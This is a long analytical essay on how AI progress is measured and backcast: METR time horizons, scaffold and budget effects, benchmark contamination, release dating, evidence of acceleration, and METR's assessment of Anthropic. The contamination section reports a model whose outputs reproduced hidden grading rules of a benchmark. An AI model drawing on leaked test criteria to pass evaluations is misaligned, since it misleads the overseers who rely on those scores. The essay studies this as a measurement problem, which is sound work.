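Much of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of task length. METR's times are for people new to a project. An expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam himself accepts. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for such an expert, the same work could be a two-hour task for METR and a 12-minute task for OpenAI. Correcting for the full factor of ten would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold.

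In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human timings on a very small and biased sample of people. As with WeirdML's guessed times, errors in these timings would distort the growth rate only if they depend on task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues got a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on their own tasks, which they think is because the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easier problems. That would make weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

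Company work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin stresses that, by METR's own account, a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited and mistakes are rarely punished. METR rated its tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, and Tadepalli reports that the average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight. Ho adds that current models can write a good email but may lack context, such as what was said at last week's meeting or how the sender feels about the job on offer.

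Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replies that METR found a similar rate of improvement on its messier tasks, even though models did worse on them. On this view, models reach a given level of skill later on messy real work but improve at about the same rate. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research. A laboratory could find out how much of Naam's gap is due to messiness by taking a sample of its researchers' actual requests, timing both experts and newcomers on them, and running each year's models on all of them.

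## Are old and new models measured on equal terms?

Old and new models are often measured on unequal terms. A model's score depends on the scaffold and computing budget an evaluator gives it, newer models' training data may include the test, and some old models are no longer available. Many of these differences make progress look faster than it was, though a few make it look slower.

### What could the model of 2023 do?

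This question has at least two meanings. It can mean what users got from the model in 2023, with the tools and prompts of the time, or what the same model could do today, with a 2026 scaffold and a larger budget.

A backcast that runs each model in the scaffold its users had at the time counts better scaffolds as part of AI progress, which suits someone studying how AI affected work. Running every model in today's scaffold shows how much the models themselves improved. This usually raises the older models' results, and it changes the slope of the trend if the scaffold helps old and new models unequally. For example, if a modern scaffold doubled GPT-4's time horizon and did nothing for Claude Opus 4.5's, the doubling time between the two models in METR's January 2026 figures would rise from 5.0 to 5.9 months.

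Both versions of the backcast are hard to produce. The historical version needs scaffolds and prompts from 2023. The modern version can change each time the backcast is updated, because a better scaffold in 2027 could raise the 2023 result again.

METR's original curve is somewhere in between. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold that carries out one command at a time. For OpenAI's o1, they used a scaffold called Triframe, which has the model propose six commands, rate each twice and run the best. They spent two to three engineer-weeks per model improving the results of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and say some models may be somewhat more capable.

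### How much do better scaffolds and bigger budgets help?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for getting more out of existing models, such as giving them tools, asking them to reason step by step and choosing the best of many answers. They measured each technique by how much more computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement. For most techniques, the developer would need more than five times as much.

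With one agent scaffold, GPT-3.5 scored higher on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt. A backcast using that scaffold would therefore show that GPT-4's basic-prompt score was already reachable in 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out. But the scaffold used about 80 times as much computing power per problem, so few users would have worked this way. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate.

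Some techniques involve a little extra training, which makes it less clear which year's progress the model represents. If an analyst trains a 2023 model on explanations written by a 2026 model, the result partly reflects progress made in 2026.

More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, where systems try to fix 500 real software issues. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared the public results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds. The model solved 168 issues in the worst scaffold and 317 in the best. Even in a single scaffold, epam-ai-run, three submissions from different dates solved 198, 277 and 314. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the difference between 198 and 314 would equal about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, or seven months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days.

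These results don't prove that the scaffolds caused the whole difference, because the teams may also have put in different amounts of effort. Some of the difference may also come from the model, because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the leaderboard's labels are inconsistent about dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the later version completed 46% of their HCAST tasks and the earlier one 38%.

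Newer models may depend less on their scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the issues in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much more elaborate one. If this is typical, running every model in a modern scaffold would help the models of 2024 more than those of late 2025, which would make progress look slower. But Davidson and colleagues found that techniques often work only once a model is large enough, so the oldest models might gain very little.

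*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small controlled test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated retail tasks. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, and that of the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 53% to 73%. Those ranges span four tasks for GPT-4o and three for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a one-task gap is too small to show that either model depends more on its scaffold.

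METR found that switching scaffolds did little to improve recent models' results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, had argued that METR's chart misses much of the recent improvement because METR doesn't use Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these tools with METR's own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 tied, doing better in Claude Code in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, while GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) barely changed its time horizon.

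*SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, instead found notable gains from the companies' own tools. But it compared them with a minimal scaffold, in which models searched and ran code much less, and its tasks differed from METR's. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its own tests run without a person. So the critic may be right that these tools helped users a lot, even though they didn't lengthen the time horizons METR measured.

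### Have new models seen the tasks?

Contamination can make the curve too steep. A model from 2023 can't have trained on a task set published in 2024, but a model from 2026 may have. Memorised answers then raise only the newer model's score. If every model has seen the tasks, the curve may become too flat, because strong models' scores have less room to rise than weak models' scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how much memorisation can add to a score. The researchers tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet turned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. The researchers then recalculated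 the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | With reproduced questions counted as wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of these questions without memorising them, but it also misses any that a model memorised and didn't write out. If these four were the only models in a backcast, the adjustment would lower its latest score by 6.6 points, from ERNIE's 85.2 to Hy3's 78.6. The error in a backcast can therefore be smaller than the largest error in any one model's score, as long as a model that memorised less is nearly as good.

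The study also compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, on a set of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of the 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for Kimi K3. In one case, the task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and the instructions didn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a difference in this direction would exaggerate progress.

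Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and reworded test questions, with more reassuring results. Deliberately training models on the test raised their accuracy on the original wording by about 19 points relative to the reworded one. But 47 public models ranked almost the same with either wording (a correlation of 0.997), which suggests that contamination had affected most of them about equally.

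This matters less for a backcast than it seems to, because a backcast often compares models from before and after a test's publication. All 47 models in the study came out after its four benchmarks, so all of them could have seen the questions. The method may also understate the problem, because *CleanScore* (2026) found that a substantial share of the benefit from a leaked question survives rewording. However, Xiao and Cheng got a similar ranking with newly written questions (correlation 0.972).

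They also found that analysts can't estimate contamination simply by comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release, because the later models tend to be more capable anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the estimated effect of contamination was strongly positive or clearly negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

Private or newly written tasks are a better solution. METR keeps most of its HCAST tasks private, and Kwa and colleagues tried three models on a few recent software issues from their own work. The results were consistent with the models' time horizons when the length of each issue was based on how long outside contractors took. But keeping tasks private doesn't stop companies from training on similar ones. METR notes that any task a computer can grade can be used for training, so computer-graded tests may overstate performance on real work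 even if no task has leaked.

### Models that nobody can run any more

Developers withdraw old models, and only those with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are sure to remain available. By 2025, for example, OpenAI had withdrawn the 2020 GPT-3 model and the 2022 GPT-3.5 models for which METR used substitutes.

Even a substitute with the same name as the original model can score differently. Kwa and colleagues measured a 23% success rate on HCAST for GPT-4's March 2023 version and 30% for its November version. An analyst who could run only the November version and plotted its score in March would have overstated the March success rate by seven percentage points. METR's later data show almost no difference between the two versions' time horizons, though, so the error might be smaller on other tasks.

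When an old model is no longer available, analysts can use its published scores, but these have problems too. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave the model different numbers of worked examples on different benchmarks and used step-by-step prompts on one of them. It is also sometimes unclear which model produced a score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found a single usable model label for only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

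Models that nobody tested can bias the curve in either direction. Progress looks too fast if the best model of 2023 is missing, because the curve starts too low, and too slow if the best model of 2026 is missing, because the curve ends too low. Recent models are easier to add later if their developers keep them available.

### Which date belongs on the chart?

Studies also define a model's release date differently. Kwa and colleagues use the first public announcement, while *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the day the public could start using the model. Laboratories may start using a model internally months before either date. The start of internal use is the most relevant date for studying how AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders rarely know it.

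Shifting a model's date by a few months can change the estimated doubling time a lot. Suppose Anthropic had been using Claude Opus 4.5 internally for four months before its release in November 2025, and an analyst moved only that model to the earlier date. The table gives the doubling time between Claude Opus 4.5 and each of three older models, based on METR's horizons.

| Starting model | Doublings up to Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time by release date | With Claude Opus 4.5 four months earlier |
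|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 13.2 | 6.1 months | 5.8 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.5 | 5.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.4 | 3.7 months | 2.1 months |

The shift barely changes the seven-year figure but almost halves the one that covers nine months. In a trend fitted to many models, moving one point would have less effect. If every model moved four months earlier, the whole curve would shift but its slope would stay the same. So the delay between internal use and release affects the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks over the years. In one of their checks, Kwa and colleagues used estimated training dates instead of release dates, and they report that their results were largely robust to such changes.

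Analysts should also record when they tested each model, because the test date shows which scaffolds were available. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best SWE-bench result is plotted at the model's 2024 release date, any later scaffold improvements will appear to have been available at release. Plotting each result at its submission date would show those improvements when they happened, which is better for a history of what users could get.

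### How to make the comparison fairer

Using the same scaffold for all models is the simplest control, but it also tests whether a model can operate that scaffold. On one of METR's tasks, the model standing in for GPT-3 kept writing commands in the wrong format, even after a reminder, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have done the task in a format it could handle.

Analysts can't correct for differences between scaffolds by adding the same number of points to every old score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that, of two scaffolds, the one that worked better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked worse with GPT-4o. A scaffold can also change how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce scientific results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 read information from images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in another scaffold.

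The alternative is to use the best scaffold known for each model. This comes closer to measuring what each model can do, but it favours popular models because more people have tried to improve their results.

Pimpale and colleagues report results for both a simple scaffold and the best public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Extending the two trends, they predicted that the best systems would reach 90% in March 2026 and that models in the simple scaffold would reach it in January 2028. The gap was much smaller on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, with predicted scores of 66% and 55% for January 2026. They think this is because people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench.

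Models can use very different amounts of computing power in the same scaffold, so a comparison on equal terms has to control for computing power separately. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

The right budget for each model depends on the question. To find out what users could afford, it makes sense to give each model the same amount of money per task, at the prices of its time. To find the limits of a model's ability, it makes more sense to raise its budget until its score stops improving. In METR's original study, most models stopped improving well before they ran out of tokens, but this shows only that longer attempts stopped helping. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what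 a human expert would have cost, so there was room to spend more on other methods, such as making many attempts and choosing the best.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. For a backcast, even running one old and one new model in both an old and a new scaffold would help. Suppose the old model scores 20% in the old scaffold and 35% in the new one, while the new model scores 70% and 80%. Users who went from the old model in the old scaffold to the new model in the new scaffold saw a gain of 60 points. The new model alone accounts for 50 of those points if measured in the old scaffold, or 45 if measured in the new one, and the rest comes from the better scaffold.

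## Can a backcast show that progress has sped up?

A backcast can show that progress on its own tasks has sped up. Showing that AI in general has improved faster is harder, and a backcast alone can't show what caused the change. The best models measured have probably improved faster at maths and programming since 2024. Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since October 2025, but researchers disagree about how much it sped up and how much AI itself contributed.

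### Faster on which scale?

In the earlier example, the best model's 50% time horizon doubles every six months. The table shows how much the horizon and the success rate on tasks that take a person one hour rise each year.

| Year | 50% horizon | Gain in horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | – | 8% | – |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 23% | 15 points |
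| 3 | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 50% | 27 points |
| 4 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 77% | 27 points |
| 5 | 16 hours | 12 hours | 92% | 15 points |

Progress keeps speeding up when measured in hours, but when measured in success rates it speeds up and then slows down. Measured in doublings, it is steady at two a year. It would also be steady on Epoch AI's capability index, which would gain about ten points a year under the rule of thumb Naam uses, that each doubling is worth about five points.

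People who look for acceleration usually measure progress in doublings or index points, because steady exponential growth is then a straight line and an upward bend means progress has sped up. The index's arbitrary units don't affect this test, since doubling every score would double the slopes before and after a bend and leave their ratio unchanged.

Even doublings aren't a completely neutral measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and the best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Each doubling in those years may therefore have required less improvement, which would make any later speed-up look smaller than it was.

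### Did the curves bend in 2024?

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2022 on, METR's 50% time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another from WeirdML. The analysis prepares each dataset in the four ways described earlier (record holders only, all main releases, and two daily series) and fits eight curves to each version.

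The slowest-growing curve is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another is a line with one bend, which the procedure uses only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity. Another uses two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, but if it bends only to follow random noise, it will usually predict badly. Epoch AI therefore compares how well the curves predict later data. It fits each curve to the data up to a cut-off (June 2024 at the earliest for its index), checks the predictions for the next six months, moves the cut-off forward by one observation and repeats.

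On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration. Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This test involves some hindsight, since nobody would have thought of sorting models this way before reasoning models existed.

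WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a speedup.

Epoch AI separately estimated that the record score on its index rose 90% faster from April 2024 and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. A 40% speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

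The break in the index comes five months before OpenAI's o1-preview, the earliest reasoning model in the data. Reasoning models could still be the cause. The full version of o1 scored seven points more than o1-preview three months later, and a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start rising before a sudden increase like that.

The size of the speed-up also depends heavily on the oldest scores. From April 2024 to November 2025, the record in Epoch AI's table rose from 127.3 to 154.0 points, or about 17 points a year. Before that, it rose about 8 points a year if we start from Google's GLaM in December 2021, but only 4 if we start from GPT-3.5 three months later. So the pace either doubled or quadrupled, depending on the starting model. A line between two records is cruder than Epoch AI's fitted trend, but the trend relies on the same uncertain early scores.

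It is also unclear whether progress moved to a new steady pace or is still accelerating. Epoch AI says that several accelerating curves predict well on any one measure, so it can't determine a growth rate. A line with one bend and a curve that keeps getting steeper can look almost the same over two years of data but give very different predictions for 2030.

### Frequent releases and lucky records

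In the same table, the record rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Companies may have made little progress that year, or they may have made progress without releasing it. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress.

Suppose the best model inside the labs starts at zero and improves by one point a month. The labs release their best model every January for two years, then every three months for the next two. A curve that holds each public score until the next release averages 0, 12, 28.5 and 40.5 points in the four years, so the yearly gain goes from 12 points to 16.5 and back to 12. Someone who looked only at the first three years would see a 38% speed-up, even though the models inside the labs improved at a constant rate.

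Joining the releases with straight lines removes the effect in this example, because all the releases lie on the same line. Epoch AI includes an interpolated version of its data for this reason. It also measures prediction errors by day, not only by release, so that periods with many releases don't count for more.

Keeping only record scores causes a different problem, because every score contains some luck and a lucky score is more likely to set a record. If two equally good models come out, the higher score will on average be about 0.6 standard errors too high. With ten such models, the highest will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. So the record can rise simply because companies release more models.

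For recent models on Epoch AI's index, the standard error is about two points. Going from two competing models to ten would therefore raise the record by about two points through luck. Over two years, that is one point a year, far too little to explain a 90% speed-up. The bias can also make progress look too slow, because scores for old models are less certain and luck may have raised the early records more. GPT-4's interval in Epoch AI's table is 18 points wide, compared with 7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

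Analysts can avoid most of this bias by retesting each record holder and plotting only the second score. They can also include every major release, whether or not it set a record, as Epoch AI does in one version of its data. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so neither release frequency nor luck is likely to explain the bend.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The evidence for a further speed-up comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

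The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. In a summary that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it says a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

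The wider range is sensible because a confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

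METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released, including one from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes the new unreleased models.

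These models raise the estimate and also help show whether progress has sped up. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A single step and a faster trend look the same until several more models have come out. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how large one step can look when it is treated as a trend. It converts Mythos Preview's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from 12 hours to 87. If that pace had continued for a year, the horizon would have reached more than 1,000 years of full-time work.

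Unreleased models also have no release date to plot. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, three months earlier, a true speed-up of 1.5 times over the past year would look like 1.9 times.

Readers can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

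thezvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That is possible, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team too. Outsiders should probably treat a doubling as METR's considered opinion, with less weight than a result they could reproduce.

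### Was Anthropic catching up?

According to Infobae, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies.

Epoch AI's index offers a rough way to test this. At the end of February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus held the record at 126.6 points. By October 2025, Anthropic's best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was almost four points ahead. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year and the record by nearly 15.

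Suppose the record had kept rising at the same pace and Anthropic had caught up with it again a year later. Anthropic would have gained nearly 19 points that year, 1.5 times its earlier pace, without any acceleration at the frontier. This is only approximate, because individual scores are uncertain by several points and AECI is a different index. But 1.5 is the bottom of METR's confidence interval, so Naam's explanation could account for a large part of the change. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which fits his explanation because their progress doesn't involve Anthropic catching up.

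OpenAI's own version of the index shows a much smaller speed-up. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% difference adds up to about three points since August 2025. A single recent model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so OpenAI's figure is weak evidence of any acceleration.

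### Has general ability sped up?

Faster progress at several companies would still not prove that AI was improving faster at most kinds of work. Epoch AI says its three accelerating measures mainly cover programming and maths, where a computer can easily check the answers. Companies train models on such tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. METR acknowledges that AECI has the same limitation.

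OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, show how much the timing of any speed-up depends on the metric. thezvi sees little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far better at most benchmarks. Perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 on. It measures only the first stage of training, so it misses the later training that produced reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

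To show that progress in general ability had sped up, researchers would need to see the trend bend upward at about the same time in several independent task sets, including tasks that people have to grade. They would also need enough earlier results to establish the old pace. WeirdML has too few, and Mertens and colleagues' worker ratings of everyday tasks cover too short a period.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

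METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration, about 80%, though it is very unsure of the number. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It also found that staff use AI mainly as an assistant, while people still direct the research.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and writing code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run.

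The timing of the acceleration is also weak evidence that AI caused it. METR measures the acceleration from October 2025, but it believes causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI may be sustaining an acceleration that something else started.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. The two explanations may overlap, since running AI agents also costs money.

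Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues more specifically that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if AI makes them more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power. He estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training, because his argument is about computing power for experiments.

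Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing power)^0.45

Suppose that AI raises research labour (work by both people and AI) 1.9-fold and Anthropic increases its R&D computing power by the same factor. Progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.42 times as fast, and the extra computing power alone 1.33 times.

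AI's share of the speed-up depends on how we define it. The extra labour alone produces 47% of the increase, but removing it while keeping the extra computing power would eliminate 63%, because computing power is more useful when there are more ideas to test. If Anthropic bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, we could credit AI with the whole increase. So part of the disagreement between 80% and less than half may be about what counts as caused by AI, which more data wouldn't resolve.

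The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase has to be plausibly attributable to AI automating research. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's investigation or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

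The condition about speed is strict because it uses the fastest earlier rate instead of the average. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic gained about 15 points in the year to February 2025, compared with its average of 12.5 points a year up to October 2025. Multiplying that average by METR's factor of 1.9 gives a new pace of about 24 points a year, which is 1.6 times Anthropic's pace in the faster year. One good year may not count as a sustained rate, and the scores are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be above two.

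METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. It says Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. That report would be much more useful if it included yearly figures for staff, experimental computing power and AI use, because others could then test how much of the speed-up each one explains.

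## Why is a backcast not a record of past forecasts?

Researchers draw a backcast after they know the results, so it doesn't show what anyone predicted. The tasks, measurements, metric and fitted curve mostly didn't exist at the dates on the chart. To learn what people expected, we need dated predictions made beforehand. Few of those address what a backcast measures, and several of the best-documented ones were too low.

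### What nobody had in March 2023

METR's chart puts GPT-4 at March 2023 with a time horizon of about four minutes, on a trend line where the horizon doubles every seven months. Nobody could have drawn this chart in 2023, so it doesn't show what well-informed people knew then.

| Part of the backcast | When it first existed |
|---|---|
| Measured time horizons | March 2025, when METR released *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
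| The seven-month trend | March 2025, from models released up to February 2025 |
| GPT-4's horizon | 2025 (5.4 minutes), revised in January 2026 (3.5 minutes) |
| The 228-task set | January 2026 |

The idea of a time horizon is older than the measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with an earlier proposal to judge general AI by the length of task at which it outperforms most human experts. But without timed tasks and test results, a proposal doesn't give forecasters a growth rate to extend.

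Forecasters before 2025 had other trends to choose from. One analysis that METR cites found that the computing power used to train AI doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but that trend came with no way to convert computing power into the length of task a model could do. Forecasters had to choose a metric without knowing which one would give a neat straight line, whereas today's analysts already know.

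Later models also affect the fitted line's values for earlier dates. METR fitted its line to models from 2019 to 2025, so the value for March 2023 depends partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two years later.

### Data vintages

Economists have a similar problem with official statistics. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of a country's output within weeks and then revise it, sometimes for years. If an economist tests an old forecasting rule on today's figures, the test uses information that the rule's users did not have at the time. To prevent this, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It contains snapshots, called vintages, of the figures as they stood at each date.

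The oldest vintage of METR's time horizons is from 2025, so an analyst can reconstruct what somebody could have known about them in the summer of 2025 but has nothing to reconstruct for 2023.

Hindsight can easily enter a measure that looks historical, as it does in *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), a study of jobs and AI. The paper starts from 19,265 task descriptions in the November 2021 edition of O*NET, a year before ChatGPT came out, but uses a language model from 2026 to judge whether a leading AI model could do each task to a professional standard. Averaging an occupation's scores gives the share of its work that AI can do.

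Gan warns that the measure is "not an ex ante exposure to the 2022 shock", because each occupation's score reflects what AI could do in 2026, not how exposed the occupation was when ChatGPT arrived in 2022. If AI only became able to do some of an accountant's tasks in 2025, that ability can't explain why a firm hired fewer accountants in 2023.

The age of the task descriptions makes almost no difference. When Gan scored the May 2026 edition of O*NET instead, the results for occupations correlated at 0.998 with the originals. The date of the judgment does matter. As an alternative, Gan uses exposure scores other researchers produced in early 2023, based on GPT-4. Among white-collar occupations, these correlate at 0.80 with the 2026 scores, so about a third of the variation in one set is unrelated to the other. Some of that difference probably comes from different scoring instructions rather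 than the three years between the two sets.

Using a different version of the data doesn't always change the result much. In 2021, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics changed how it estimates employment and recalculated some earlier years with the new method. Gan estimated how employment growth from 2016 to 2019 varied with the kind of work people do, and got −0.136 with the figures as first published and −0.139 with the recalculated ones.

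### Did METR's trend predict what came next?

METR's trend can be tested as a forecast only on models released after METR published it. The March 2025 study already included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, so neither it nor any earlier model can be used for that test.

The study reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and the most recent models gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. To turn either figure into a prediction, we can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes:

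predicted horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days since 24 February 2025 ÷ doubling time in days)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At METR's more exact long-run doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon would have doubled 1.67 times by then, reaching 3.2 hours. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would have doubled 3.25 times, reaching 9.5 hours.

| Model | Released | Seven-month trend | 3.5-month trend | METR's estimate |
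|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
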